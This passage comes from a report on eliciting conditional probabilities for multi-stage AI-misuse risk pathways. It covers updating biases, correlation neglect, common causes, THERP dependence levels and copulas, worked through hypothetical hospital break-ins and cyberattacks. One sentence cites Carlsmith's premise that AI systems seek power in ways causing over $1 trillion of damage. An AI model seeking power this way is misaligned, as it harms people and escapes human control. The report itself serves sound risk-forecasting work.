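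*Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking* (Ellis and Spiegler, 2026) offers a theory of why it is harder to reason from a supposed event than from an observed one. In its model, people draw conclusions by moving from one event to related events, and they take fewer of these steps when the first event is imagined. One example is a sealed-bid auction for an object worth the same to everyone. Winning means that the other bidder offered less, which suggests that they thought the object was worth less. Bidders tend to overlook this because they have not won yet, so they pay too much. In an open auction, where they can watch the other bids, people come closer to the best strategy.

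The model predicts that an estimator who draws no conclusions from imagined events will treat related events as unrelated. In a pathway, they would give each stage its marginal probability, which is the mistake that made the hospital total a fifteenth of its correct value. The theory fits many earlier experiments, but nobody has tested it on a chain of stages like those in an AI forecast.

### What too little updating does to a total

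A modest gap at each stage can make the total probability more than twice as large. Suppose that a pathway has five conditional stages and that estimators give each the average answer from the election experiment. The average answer from supposing was 0.53, which multiplies to 4 per cent over five stages, while the average answer from learning was 0.64, which multiplies to 11 per cent. This is only a rough illustration of the arithmetic, not an estimate of any AI risk, because the answers come from students judging an old election.

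The bias lowers the total when each stage makes the next one more likely, and raises it when a stage makes the next one less likely. In the election experiment, the supposers moved about 15 per cent as far from the control group's average as the learners did. The table applies that share to the original hospital example and to the version in which the AI company notices the misuse and warns hospitals.

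| Probability of a break-in | AI help unknown | Correct, given AI help | Answer after too little updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Company warns hospitals | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.054 |

The first answer is a third too low, and the second is 2.7 times too high.

In some AI pathways, a stage has effects that make later stages more likely and others that make them less likely. Carlsmith's fourth premise is that AI systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage. Such damage would show that the systems were dangerous and hard to control, which makes a complete loss of human power more likely. It might also lead governments to shut the systems down, which would make that loss less likely. An estimator who fails to imagine the damage will underestimate both effects, and the organiser can't tell whether the answer is too high or too low without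 knowing which effect is larger. A general correction, such as raising every conditional answer by a tenth, would therefore be a mistake.

### Causes that the condition pushes out of mind

Mentioning a condition can also make people forget other causes. Before the 2010 elections to the US Congress, Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman asked people how likely the Republicans were to win the House of Representatives. Some of them also read weak evidence for a Republican win, a newspaper's endorsement of a single candidate. Those who read it gave an average rating of 56.3 out of 100, compared with 64.8 for those who did not (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2013). Other participants had agreed that the evidence favoured the Republicans, so it should have raised the rating or left it unchanged.

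The researchers attribute this to people concentrating on the endorsement and neglecting everything else that could produce a Republican win. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, propose a social explanation, in which people draw conclusions from a speaker's choice to mention this evidence. For example, they might think that a speaker with a better argument would have used it.

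Either mechanism could affect a question about a pathway. For example, if an estimator reads that the group has used an AI model to write phishing emails, and then thinks only about the emails and forgets the unpatched server, they will put the probability of the break-in at 0.12 instead of 0.2.

*Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference* tested a remedy. Participants learned about invented categories, such as a type of star, in which one feature could cause another. In one version, the named cause produced the effect with probability 0.4, and unnamed causes produced it in 75 per cent of cases where the named cause was absent. The correct probability of the effect, given the named cause, is 1 − 0.6 × 0.25, or 0.85. Participants tended to neglect the other causes even though they had a diagram. Their answers came close to the correct ones in an easier version of the task, where they were told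 whether the other causes were present or absent.

An organiser can use the same remedy by stating, for example, that the hospital has an unpatched server. The answer then applies only to hospitals with such a server, so the organiser also has to ask about hospitals without one and weight the two answers by how common each case is among groups with AI help. A simpler precaution is to ask about a break-in "by any method", which may help, although none of these experiments tested that wording.

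### Checking a conditional answer against a joint one

In earlier work with coloured shapes, Zhao and colleagues tested whether people work out a conditional probability by dividing in their heads. They divided each person's estimate for "red square" by that person's estimate for "red", and also by the sum of that person's estimates for "red square" and "red but not square". The two calculations are mathematically equivalent, but they give different results because people's estimates for the two parts usually add up to more than their estimate for "red".

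The first three columns of numbers come from the second experiment with shapes, and the last column comes from the survey about future events such as a NASA merger and a Mars landing.

| | Low | Medium | High | Future events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.89 | unknown |
| Direct answer | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Joint ÷ condition | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Joint ÷ sum of the two parts | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

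People evidently don't divide the joint probability by their estimate for the condition. The second calculation fits much better, which suggests that they may weigh the event happening against it not happening once the condition holds. Zhao and colleagues warn that people may not actually reason this way either.

The organiser can still use the chain rule to check whether an estimator's answers are consistent. For the first two hospital stages, the organiser asks separately for P(A), P(B given A) and P(A and B). Suppose an estimator gives 0.5 for AI help, 0.2 for a break-in given AI help, and 0.16 for both together. The first two answers multiply to 0.10, which is lower than the joint answer of 0.16. The joint answer implies a conditional probability of 0.16 ÷ 0.5, or 0.32. If the final stage has a probability of 0.4 given the first two, the probability of the whole pathway would be 4 per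 cent using the direct conditional answer and 6.4 per cent using the joint one.

Such mismatches are likely to be common. In the survey about future events, the average answers were 0.46 for the condition and 0.45 for the conditional probability, which multiply to 0.21, but the average for both events together was 0.43. With shapes, the direct conditional answers were nearer the truth than the joint estimates divided by the estimates for the condition, so an organiser who has to choose between them should normally keep the direct answer. It is better to show the estimator the conflict in numbers of cases and let them decide which figure they no longer believe. Out of 1,000 years, their answers imply 500 with AI help and 160 with both AI help and a break-in, but they also said that only a fifth of the 500, or 100, would include a break-in.

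The check works only if estimators don't notice it, because otherwise they can multiply the first two answers to get the third. Zhao and colleagues could hide it by mixing the questions about shapes with many others. They thought this would not work for memorable future events, so for those they asked different people different questions. An organiser with enough estimators can do the same and compare group averages.

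Language models are easier to check, because an organiser can ask each question in a separate session. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) did this with eight models in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They counted a violation when the answers conflicted at least as badly as giving 50 per cent to an event and 60 per cent to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the two-stage check in 41 per cent of cases on one set of questions and 66 per cent on another. It failed a three-stage version in 30 and 54 per cent of cases, respectively. Models have improved so much since 2024 that these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

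The link with accuracy may last longer. Models that did worse on the two-stage check also made worse forecasts, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on the two sets of questions. Part of this is simply that better models do better at both. The correlations were much weaker, 0.20 and −0.11, for another check, which uses the probability of the later event with and without the condition:

P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) + P(B given not A) × P(not A)

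Someone who answers 0.5 to everything passes this check but fails the two-stage one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. Paleka and colleagues also adjusted one model's answers to satisfy this rule and two simpler ones, but this did not reliably improve its forecasts.

Both checks can miss the most important error here, which is ignoring the condition. An estimator who does this might give a break-in a probability of 0.12 with AI help, 0.12 without it and 0.12 overall, and give AI help and a break-in together a probability of 0.06. These answers are coherent, so the organiser can spot the problem only by noticing that the first two are the same and asking whether the estimator really thinks AI help makes no difference.

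### Observing a stage and bringing it about

"Given that the group has AI help" can mean either that we learn the group has help or that someone gives the group help. These two readings give different probabilities if groups that get help differ from those that don't. Suppose half of all groups are skilled, and skilled groups are better both at getting past an AI model's safeguards and at breaking into networks.

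| | Skilled groups | Unskilled groups | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that gets AI help | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Break-in, among groups that get help | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Break-in, among groups that don't | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Break-in if every group had help | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Break-in if no group had help | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

In these figures, as in the original example, a break-in is five times as likely with AI help as without it. But here AI help only doubles each group's chances. The rest of the difference arises because four-fifths of the groups with help are skilled, compared with one-fifth of those without it.

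A forecast of what will happen needs the probability from observing, 0.20, because the groups that reach the second stage will be mostly skilled. A decision about a safeguard or a release needs the probabilities from bringing the stage about. Suppose the company considers removing its safeguards, so that every group gets help. AI-assisted break-ins would rise from 10 to 14 per cent, because the additional groups are mostly unskilled. An analyst who raises P(A) from 0.5 to 1 but leaves P(B given A) at 0.2 will wrongly predict that they double to 20 per cent.

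Incident records let analysts compare groups that chose to use AI with groups that did not, while a trial that randomly assigns AI access measures the effect of providing it. An organiser who gives estimators both kinds of evidence should say which is which.

People easily mix up the two meanings. *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference* mentions several studies in which people confused what their actions cause with what they indicate. For instance, in the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to help each other, and some people cooperate as if their own choice were evidence of the other player's. To keep the meanings apart, the organiser can write "suppose you learn that the group obtained help" for the first and "suppose the company gave every group access" for the second. The distinction is necessary whatever the wording, but no one has tested whether these phrases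 make estimators respect it.

### Writing the question

The hospital's second stage could take this form, with the first meaning intended:

1. It is 31 December, and you have just learned that the group obtained useful help from a commercial AI model during the year. You don't know whether it broke into the hospital's network. What are the two or three most likely ways it got the help?
2. In each case, what else is probably true about the group, the AI model and the hospital's defences?
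3. Out of 1,000 years like this, in how many does the group break in, by any method?
4. Suppose you had learned instead that the group got no such help. Out of 1,000 years like that, in how many does it break in?

The first step matters because the reason a condition came about can change what follows from it. Zhao and colleagues point out that NASA might merge with the European Space Agency to compete with Asian space programmes or because of budget cuts, and that people often think of only one scenario. In the hospital case, suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the group got help because the safeguards failed for everyone, and a two-in-three chance that it got help because it was unusually skilled. If the probability of a break-in is 0.10 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, the correct answer is 0.20. An estimator who thinks only of failed safeguards will answer 0.10.

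The organiser should let estimators suggest reasons the condition came about, or offer several. A single detailed story would change the question, because the answer would apply only if the condition came about in that way. The story's vividness might also raise the estimate, as the invasion of Poland did.

The evidence for these devices varies a great deal.

| Device | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Ask for the conditional probability directly | Tested with coloured shapes, and more accurate than dividing the joint estimate by the estimate for the condition |
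| Say whether other causes are present | Tested with invented categories, and brought answers close to the correct ones |
| Ask about A and not A together | Tested with balls in bags, and removed the added error only for symmetric evidence |
| Ask how the condition came about | Plausible |
| Ask what else would then be true | Plausible, and close to a suggestion by Aina and colleagues |
| Present the condition as news | Plausible |
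| Vary the order of the questions | Plausible as a way to detect order effects |

Even with asymmetric evidence, asking about A and not A together is worth the small extra effort. Participants who answered for both colours took 46 seconds per round, compared with 31 for those who answered for one. With both answers, you can also spot impossible combinations, because P(B given A) and P(B given not A) can't both be higher than P(B), or both lower. In the experiment with bags, 14 per cent of paired answers broke this rule when people supposed one colour at a time, compared with 8 per cent when they supposed both together.

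All estimators should get the same wording. Fox found in *Partition-Edit-Count* that small changes in wording, irrelevant information and the way a problem groups events all affected people's answers to conditional questions. His explanation is that people divide the possibilities into cases, cross out those that the condition rules out and count the rest. Estimators might therefore give a break-in a higher probability if the listed outcomes are "phishing", "stolen password" and "no break-in" than if they are "break-in" and "no break-in".

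It is safer for organisers to collect estimators' own answers before showing them a conditional probability from a published study. *Learning from conditional probabilities* (Strößner and Hahn, 2024) notes that researchers have rarely studied how people revise their beliefs when they receive such a figure, and that probability theory does not always determine a single correct revision.

Half of the estimators, chosen at random, can answer for A first and the other half for not A first. Aina and colleagues randomised the order of the two colours but did not report whether it made a difference. With ten estimators, comparing five against five will reveal only a large effect, but randomising still prevents one order from influencing everyone in the same direction.

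If there are enough estimators, a few can estimate the probability of the break-in without being told about AI help, like the control group in the election experiment. Suppose their average is 0.12 and the average given AI help is 0.13. Either the estimators think AI help hardly matters, or they have not really imagined it. The organiser can find out by asking the estimators who assumed AI help what they would expect to see if the group attempting the break-in had it. If that group ever does get AI help, the organiser can ask for the probability again.

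## Handling dependence between stages

In the hospital example, an estimator judging the break-in had to allow for one earlier event. The later stages of a longer pathway depend on several earlier events, often because whatever helped the attackers at the first stage is still helping them at the fifth. Ignoring this dependence can make the estimated probability of the whole pathway many times too low, and allowing for only part of it leaves a smaller error that is easier to miss.

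A second hypothetical attacker shows the size of both errors. The harm requires six stages, and the attacker attempts all six even after failing one. Half of such attackers are skilled and pass each stage with probability 0.9, and the other half are unskilled and pass each with probability 0.1. Nothing else links the stages, so they are independent given the attacker's skill.

A skilled attacker passes all six with probability 0.9⁶, or 0.531, and an unskilled one with probability 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The correct total is therefore

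0.5 × 0.531 + 0.5 × 0.000001 = 0.266, or 27 per cent.

If an analyst instead multiplies the marginal probabilities, the result is too low. Each stage has a marginal probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the product is 0.5⁶, or 1.6 per cent, which is a seventeenth of the correct answer.

Another analyst conditions each stage on the one just before it. An attacker passes any two given stages with probability 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1², or 0.41. Dividing by 0.5, the probability of passing the earlier stage, gives a conditional probability of 0.82. The first stage has no predecessor, so its probability remains 0.5, and the estimate for passing all six stages is 0.5 × 0.82⁵, or 19 per cent.

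This second analyst looks back only one stage, and so ignores the evidence from earlier stages. Passing one stage raises the chance that the attacker is skilled from 50 to 90 per cent, and passing two raises it to almost 99 per cent, but this analyst's estimate stays at 90 per cent however many stages the attacker has passed.

| Stage | Chance the attacker is skilled, given success at all earlier stages | Passes, given all earlier stages | Passes, given only the stage before |
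|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Product | | 27% | 19% |

Skill is a common cause here, meaning that it makes several stages more or less likely together. The AI model's capability and the quality of the target's defences can also be common causes.

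### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect means treating related things as if they were independent. It can distort the estimate for a single stage when someone counts related pieces of evidence separately, and the total when someone treats related stages as unrelated.

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested how people handle related evidence. Participants, mostly students in Bonn, estimated how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate that was right on average. One group saw the four estimates, for example 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best answer was their average, 7.75. The other group saw A's 12 and the averages of A and B (10.5), A and C (11), and A and D (6).

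The second group had the same information, since anyone who knows that A reported 12 and that A and B average 10.5 can work out that B reported 9. But averaging the four numbers on the screen gives 9.88, because A's high estimate is in all of them. The typical answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. Participants knew how the computers produced the numbers and had to pass a quiz on it before starting.

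In nine of ten such tasks, the groups' answers differed significantly, each time in the direction expected from double counting. The researchers also gave each person a score, where 0 means fully correcting for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. Enke and Zimmermann report in their appendix that, with 47 people in each group, the median score was 0.68 for those who saw overlapping numbers and 0.05 for those who did not. Most people scored close to 0 or 1, so the average doesn't show the split between those who saw the problem and those who missed it. Tripling the payment for accuracy made people work longer but didn't improve their answers.

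Double counting does not push estimates up or down in general. Computer A was as likely to be too low as too high, so although each answer swung too far towards A's number, the errors cancelled over many tasks. In the example above, double counting happened to help because the true number was 10. Someone judging one stage of one pathway cannot rely on such luck. If a security company describes a single AI-assisted break-in and two newspapers and a think tank repeat the story, someone who counts four pieces of evidence will move their estimate too far.

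The number of messages affects correlation neglect more than the difficulty of the arithmetic does. Neglect disappeared when Enke and Zimmermann used only two computers and one average, although that version was very easy because the average was itself the right answer. When they kept two computers but showed four messages based on them, the neglect score rose by about 0.34, even though people could still copy the right answer from one of the messages. Drawing attention to the overlap reduced neglect. People who alternated between overlapping and separate estimates scored 0.25 lower than those who saw only overlapping ones, and a hint to think carefully about how the averages arose worked about as well. An organiser can therefore write the original source next to every item in the briefing material, so that estimators see which reports rest on the same incident or test.

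### Treating related events as independent

Evidence on the other kind of neglect comes from *Correlation Neglect in Student-to-School Matching* (Rees-Jones, Shorrer and Tergiman, 2020), in which 165 students at Penn State University applied to two of three imaginary colleges. College A paid $10 to anyone it admitted, B paid $5 and C paid $2.50. Each admitted applicants whose random test score, from 0 to 99, reached its minimum.

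In one version, all three colleges used the same score, with minimums of 50, 45 and 0 for A, B and C. A student rejected by A has a score below 50 and needs at least 45 to get into B, which gives a 10 per cent chance. In the matching version, each college used a separate test, and B's minimum was 90, so the chance of getting into B after a rejection by A was also 10 per cent. Applying to A and B therefore has the same consequences in both versions. That pair of applications is worth $5.25 on average, compared with $6.25 for A and C.

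Only 10.9 per cent of the students applied to A and B when the tests were separate, but 48.5 per cent did when all the colleges used one test. Across nine such pairs of problems, the shares were 23.4 and 43.5 per cent. In one pair, B's minimum was higher than A's, so when there was one test, anyone whom A rejected was certain to fail at B too. Even so, 26.7 per cent chose that combination. When the researchers showed the payoffs and their probabilities directly, students picked the safer option 87 per cent of the time, so a taste for risk doesn't explain the result.

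A follow-up with 165 people online used randomly chosen minimums. Their choices fitted probabilities calculated as if every college had its own test, whether or not it did. Rees-Jones and colleagues note that this could happen because people don't notice the connection or because they notice it but can't work out what a rejection implies. An organiser has to guard against both problems.

If A and B use the same test, with minimums of 50 and 45, the chance that both would admit a random student is 50 per cent, but someone who assumes independence gets 0.5 × 0.55, or 27.5 per cent. The chance that at least one would admit the student is 55 per cent, but assuming independence gives 77.5 per cent. Someone who ignores a shared cause of success will therefore underestimate the chance that all the required stages in a chain succeed and overestimate the chance that at least one of several alternative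 routes succeeds.

Investors make similar mistakes. Eyster and Weizsäcker (2016), in *Correlation Neglect in Portfolio Choice*, gave people pairs of investment problems that offered the same possible returns but had differently correlated assets. Many people failed to choose equivalent portfolios in both problems, partly because they treated correlated assets as uncorrelated and partly because they split their money equally, much as people estimating probabilities start by giving each option on a list an equal share.

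People do not always neglect correlation. *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* (2018) found no evidence of the kind of correlation neglect it tested for when people valued a lottery after watching the results of that lottery and a related one. But a six-stage pathway is more complex than most of these tasks, and estimators are not given the numbers.

Warnings alone may not be enough. In a second experiment with 1,999 people, Rees-Jones and colleagues tried five ways of explaining the single test, and most had small and statistically insignificant effects. The best, modelled on advice from Britain's university admissions service, removed about half of the problem. Letting people watch cases may also help. *How to alleviate correlation neglect in investment decisions* found that investors neglected correlation less when they sampled returns one draw at a time than when they read the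 probabilities. An organiser could show estimators 20 simulated attackers, each with six passes or failures, and ask whether the pattern looks right. This method is untested for pathways, but estimators would not need to use statistics.

### Looking back only one stage

The nine cyber models from SaferAI are the most detailed chained estimates of AI risk so far, and they use the shortcut that turned 27 per cent into 19. Murray and colleagues start from the chain rule, but then argue that, because an attack fails if any tactic fails, conditioning on the previous tactic alone is "equivalent". Their experts accordingly estimated

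P(sᵢ given sᵢ₋₁ and B)

where sᵢ is success at one tactic, sᵢ₋₁ is success at the tactic before it, and B is the AI model's score on a benchmark, a standard test of its abilities.

The argument doesn't hold as stated. The attack in the six-stage example also fails if any stage fails, yet the shortcut loses almost a third of the total. Even when every stage is necessary, the earlier stages may contain information that the last one lacks.

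The shortcut does give the right total in two situations. The first is when success at the previous stage implies success at all the ones before it. If the attacker gives up after the first failure, for example, only attackers who have passed stages 1 and 2 can pass stage 3. "Given that stage 3 succeeded" then covers all three stages, and the correct answer for stage 4 is 0.90 instead of 0.82. The second is when no common cause carries over, so that once you know the result of the previous stage, older results don't change the probability of the next. For example, if an intruder's chance of reaching the patient records depends only on which password they now hold, it doesn't matter how they got it.

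Neither situation clearly applies to the cyber models. Many real attacks do stop at the first failure, which favours the shortcut. But Murray and colleagues point out that an attacker may use the tactics in a different order from the one in their product, and may use one tactic several times. Success at the tactic listed just before then doesn't guarantee success at the rest. They also note that attempts at a single tactic can be linked, because an intruder who has found a way to move between machines can reuse it, making later attempts more likely to work. They ask experts for one probability that covers all the attempts, so the expert has to account for this link.

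The scenario the experts imagined matters more than the notation. An expert who pictures an attack that has succeeded so far will condition on all the earlier successes without being told to. In SaferAI's methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe the estimates as conditional on the success of "previous steps", in the plural, which suggests the same reading. An organiser can remove the doubt by writing "given that the attack has succeeded at every earlier step" in each question.

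### What the benchmark score absorbs

Conditioning on B also reduces the dependence between stages, as Murray and colleagues point out. A capable AI model helps at many stages, so its capability is a common cause, and holding the score fixed removes the part of the dependence that comes from capability.

How much it removes depends on how well the score tracks whatever links the stages. Suppose half the attackers in the six-stage example use a high-scoring AI model and half use a low-scoring one. In the middle row of the table, 80 per cent of attackers using the high-scoring model are skilled, compared with 20 per cent of those using the low-scoring model. The analyst calculates a total for each score and then averages the two.

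| What the score reveals about skill | Correct total | Conditioning on the previous stage | Multiplying marginals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | 19% | 1.6% |
| Right in 80% of cases | 27% | 21% | 8.2% |
| Everything | 27% | 27% | 27% |

A perfect indicator of the attacker's skill makes every method exact, because the stages are independent once you know that skill. A fairly good indicator cuts the error from multiplying marginals by a factor of five but barely improves the shortcut.

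The scores in the cyber models are probably far from perfect measures of an AI model's abilities. Each factor uses either Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Neither measures how well an AI model deceives people, and Murray and colleagues call the lack of a benchmark for such skills a limitation. Even a perfect measure of the AI model would leave out the human attackers and the defenders. The cyber models partly address this by fixing the type of attacker and target, such as a criminal group of middling ability that attacks small businesses. But groups of the same type still differ, and so do small businesses. A business with unpatched servers and no backups is an easier target at almost every stage.

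### Making the common cause a separate variable

The most direct remedy is to ask about the common cause itself. The estimators first say how likely each level of it is, then judge every stage separately for each level. The analyst multiplies within each level and takes the weighted average of the products:

P(all stages) = P(skilled) × P(all stages given skilled) + P(unskilled) × P(all stages given unskilled)

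This calculation gave the 27 per cent. The order of operations is essential, because averaging the two levels at each stage before multiplying gives 1.6 per cent again.

Without this method, estimators judging stage 5 given four earlier successes have to work out what those successes imply about the attacker, which is difficult. If they updated as little as the students who only supposed election results, moving about 15 per cent of the way from 0.5 to the correct answer at each stage, their total would be 2.7 per cent, hardly better than ignoring dependence. If they are asked about a skilled attacker instead, they only have to judge how well skilled attackers do. They still have to imagine such an attacker, but many security experts have met people of this type.

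A good common cause makes the stages roughly independent within each of its levels. To find candidates, the organiser can ask what would make several stages easier at once, then test each answer by asking, "If you already knew the group was skilled, would its success at stage 2 still change your mind about stage 3?" If it would, something else links the two stages, perhaps the hospital's defences. Each level also needs a description that all estimators will interpret the same way. For example, "skilled" could mean that the group has broken into at least three organisations of this size in the past two years.

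Much of the uncertainty then lies in the share of attackers who are skilled. If that share is 30 per cent instead of half, the total falls from 27 to 16 per cent. If it stays at half but skilled attackers pass each stage with probability 0.85 instead of 0.9, the total falls to 19 per cent. The estimates for unskilled attackers hardly matter, because even with a 0.3 chance of passing each stage, these attackers would add less than 0.1 percentage points. The organiser can therefore spend most of the estimators' time on the share of skilled attackers and how often those attackers succeed.

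Adding a second common cause with two levels doubles the number of stage probabilities to elicit. Six stages need 12 with one two-level cause, and 24 if the hospital's defences are added as a second, because the two causes have four combinations of levels. Murray and colleagues describe common causes as an option in their methodology but say they left them out of the cyber example for simplicity. Later in the same paper, however, they say the models handle shared causes using this option, so anyone who reuses the models should check the network itself.

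### THERP's five levels of dependence

Nuclear engineers faced this problem when estimating human error. An operator who overlooks one warning light is more likely than usual to overlook the next, perhaps because they are tired or have misunderstood what is happening. In 1983, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published a handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that described THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. The analyst starts with p, the probability of an outcome at one task considered alone, and picks one of five levels of dependence on the previous task. A formula then gives the probability of that outcome if the previous task had the same outcome.

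| Level | Formula | If p is 0.5 | Total for the six-stage example | If p is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.50 | 1.6% | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19p) ÷ 20 | 0.53 | 2.0% | 0.06 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) ÷ 7 | 0.57 | 3.0% | 0.15 |
| High | (1 + p) ÷ 2 | 0.75 | 12% | 0.51 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 |

Each formula moves the probability from p towards 1, by a twentieth of the distance for low dependence, a seventh for moderate and half for high. With high dependence, the attacker's probability for each stage after the first is (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2, or 0.75, and the total probability across all six stages is 0.5 × 0.75⁵, or about 12 per cent.

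The correct total of 27 per cent lies between the totals for high dependence (12 per cent) and complete dependence (50 per cent), and THERP has no level between them. The levels are risky to use on a long chain because they are coarse and small differences multiply. They work better in the hospital pathway, where the marginal probability of a break-in is 0.12. Low dependence on AI help gives a conditional probability of 0.16 and moderate dependence gives 0.25, on either side of the correct 0.20.

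Low dependence also has a larger effect than its name suggests when an event is rare. Suppose two safety reviewers at an AI company each miss a dangerous request one time in 100. If they work independently, both miss it one time in 10,000. Low dependence raises that to about 6 in 10,000, and high dependence to about 50. The formula for low dependence never gives a conditional probability below 0.05, however small p is. That floor may be sensible caution for two people with the same training and instructions, but it is a strong assumption for a stage that has little to do with the one before.

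The formulas can't represent a success that makes the next stage less likely, as when the AI company notices the misuse and warns hospitals. They also account for dependence on just the previous task. But estimators only have to choose a word, which makes the formulas useful when the stage probabilities come from separate statistics and nobody has judged them together.

### Rank correlations and copulas

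Statisticians often describe dependence with a rank correlation. For example, one could rank a hundred attackers by how well they do at stage 1 and again by how well they do at stage 2. The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Because it uses only the order, it works for quantities in any units, such as the number of attackers and the damage in dollars.

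A copula is a formula that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one. It leaves each stage's probability unchanged and controls only how the stages depend on each other. For stages that either succeed or fail, you can imagine that each attacker gets a hidden score at every stage and passes if the score is high enough. If the probability of success at a stage is 0.5, attackers with scores in the top half pass; if it is 0.2, only those in the top fifth do. The copula links the scores, so an attacker with a high score at one stage tends to have a high score at the next.

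Estimators don't have to think in correlations. The organiser can ask, "Of 100 attackers in the top half at stage 1, how many are also in the top half at stage 2?" An answer of 50 means no relation and 100 means a perfect one. For the most common choice, the normal copula, the answer as a fraction is

½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

where r is the correlation between the two scores and the angle is in radians. The analyst solves this for r and can convert it to a rank correlation, which is slightly smaller. Applying the same answer to every pair of stages in the six-stage example gives these totals:

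| Answer out of 100 | Rank correlation | Total for six stages |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 67 | 0.48 | 14% |
| 82 | 0.83 | 30% |
| 100 | 1 | 50% |

With the correct answer, 82, the copula gives a total of 30 per cent, slightly above the true figure of 27. The copula reproduces the relation between any two stages exactly, but these pairwise relations don't determine how often all six stages succeed together. The normal copula assumes that ability varies smoothly, so some attackers are almost sure to pass every stage, whereas in the example no attacker has a better than 0.9 chance at any stage. The table also shows that an estimator who answers 67 instead of 82 halves the total.

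Eliciting a rank correlation is unnecessarily indirect for stages with a yes-or-no result. An expert who estimates that 82 of 100 attackers who pass one stage would also pass the next has already given a conditional probability, which the chain rule can use directly. Rank correlations are more useful for quantities. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their cyber models don't measure the link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although better odds should attract more attackers. If a bad year has 30 groups with a 6 per cent chance each, and a good year has 10 groups with a 2 per cent chance each, the expected number of successes averages 1.0 across the two years. Multiplying the average number of groups, 20, by the average chance, 4 per cent, gives only 0.8.

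### What each method asks of estimators

The methods differ in how many judgements they need and in what estimators have to picture.

| Method | Judgements for six stages | What the estimator pictures | Total in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on all earlier stages | 6 probabilities | An attacker who has passed every stage so far | 27% |
| One common cause, two levels | 13 probabilities | A skilled attacker, then an unskilled one | 27% |
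| THERP levels | 6 probabilities and 5 levels | How closely each stage follows the last | 12% (high) or 50% (complete) |
| Normal copula | 6 probabilities and 15 correlations | How closely each pair of stages goes together | 30% |

These totals assume that the estimators answer every question correctly, which flatters the first method most, because it requires the hardest inference.

In *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017) reviewed research on how to elicit judgements about dependence from experts. The form of the question has to serve aims that can conflict, such as being easy for the expert, fitting the analyst's model and producing answers that are consistent with each other. Werner and colleagues found much less guidance on this for several related quantities than for one quantity at a time, and researchers have not settled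 which method suits which problem. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) compared six kinds of question and found that people who stated a correlation directly were more accurate, and found the task easier, than those who answered in other forms. Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles have written practical guidance, based on case studies, for organisers who decide to ask for correlations.

The correlations must also be consistent with each other. If the scores for stages 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9, and so do the scores for stages 2 and 3, then the correlation between stages 1 and 3 must be at least 0.62. An estimator who judges each pair separately can easily give correlations that cannot all be true, and the analyst then has to change some of them or ask the estimator to revise them.

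The strongest practical argument for keeping a model small is that the number of pairs rises from 10 with five quantities to 45 with ten. The formula is n × (n − 1) ÷ 2, so a model that used all 14 ATT&CK tactics would have 91 pairs. Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling the links can introduce new quantities so uncertain that they defeat the purpose. In the copula table, for example, changing one answer from 67 to 82 doubles the total, and few people could say with confidence which answer is right for a kind of attack that has never happened.

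But assuming independence does not avoid the uncertainty, because it amounts to answering 50 for every pair, which in this example is the worst plausible answer. Merging stages is a better way to save effort. If the organiser combined the six stages into three pairs and asked about each pair as a whole, each would have a marginal probability of 0.41. Even wrongly multiplying these marginals would give 0.41³, or 6.9 per cent, over four times the result for six separate stages. Estimators who judge a pair well take account of the link between its two stages, which leaves fewer links for the analyst to get wrong.

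### Choosing a method

By default, elicitors should condition each stage on success at all earlier stages and state that condition in each question. This requires the fewest estimates, and if they are correct, their product is the correct probability of the whole pathway, however the stages depend on each other.

The organiser should switch to a separate variable when one factor clearly affects three or more stages and estimators can say how common each of its levels is. To check whether the extra work is worthwhile, one or two people can guess the stage probabilities for a favourable and an unfavourable level. The analyst then divides the weighted average of the two products by the product of the marginals. In the six-stage example the ratio is 17, so the variable is needed. If the ratio is 1.2 and the estimators' answers differ fivefold, they shouldork on the stage estimates instead. Where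 two factors both produce a large ratio, it is usually better to fix one in the scenario description, as the cyber models do with the type of attacker, and vary the other.

THERP's dependence levels are for stage probabilities that come from separate sources and that nobody can judge together. The analyst should then calculate the overall probability at two neighbouring levels and report both. Rank correlations and copulas are for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, and make most sense when the correlation can be estimated from data. An analyst who has neither such data nor a common cause that estimators can describe should merge the stages that seem most closely linked and ask about them in one question.

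## Choosing estimators and running the rounds

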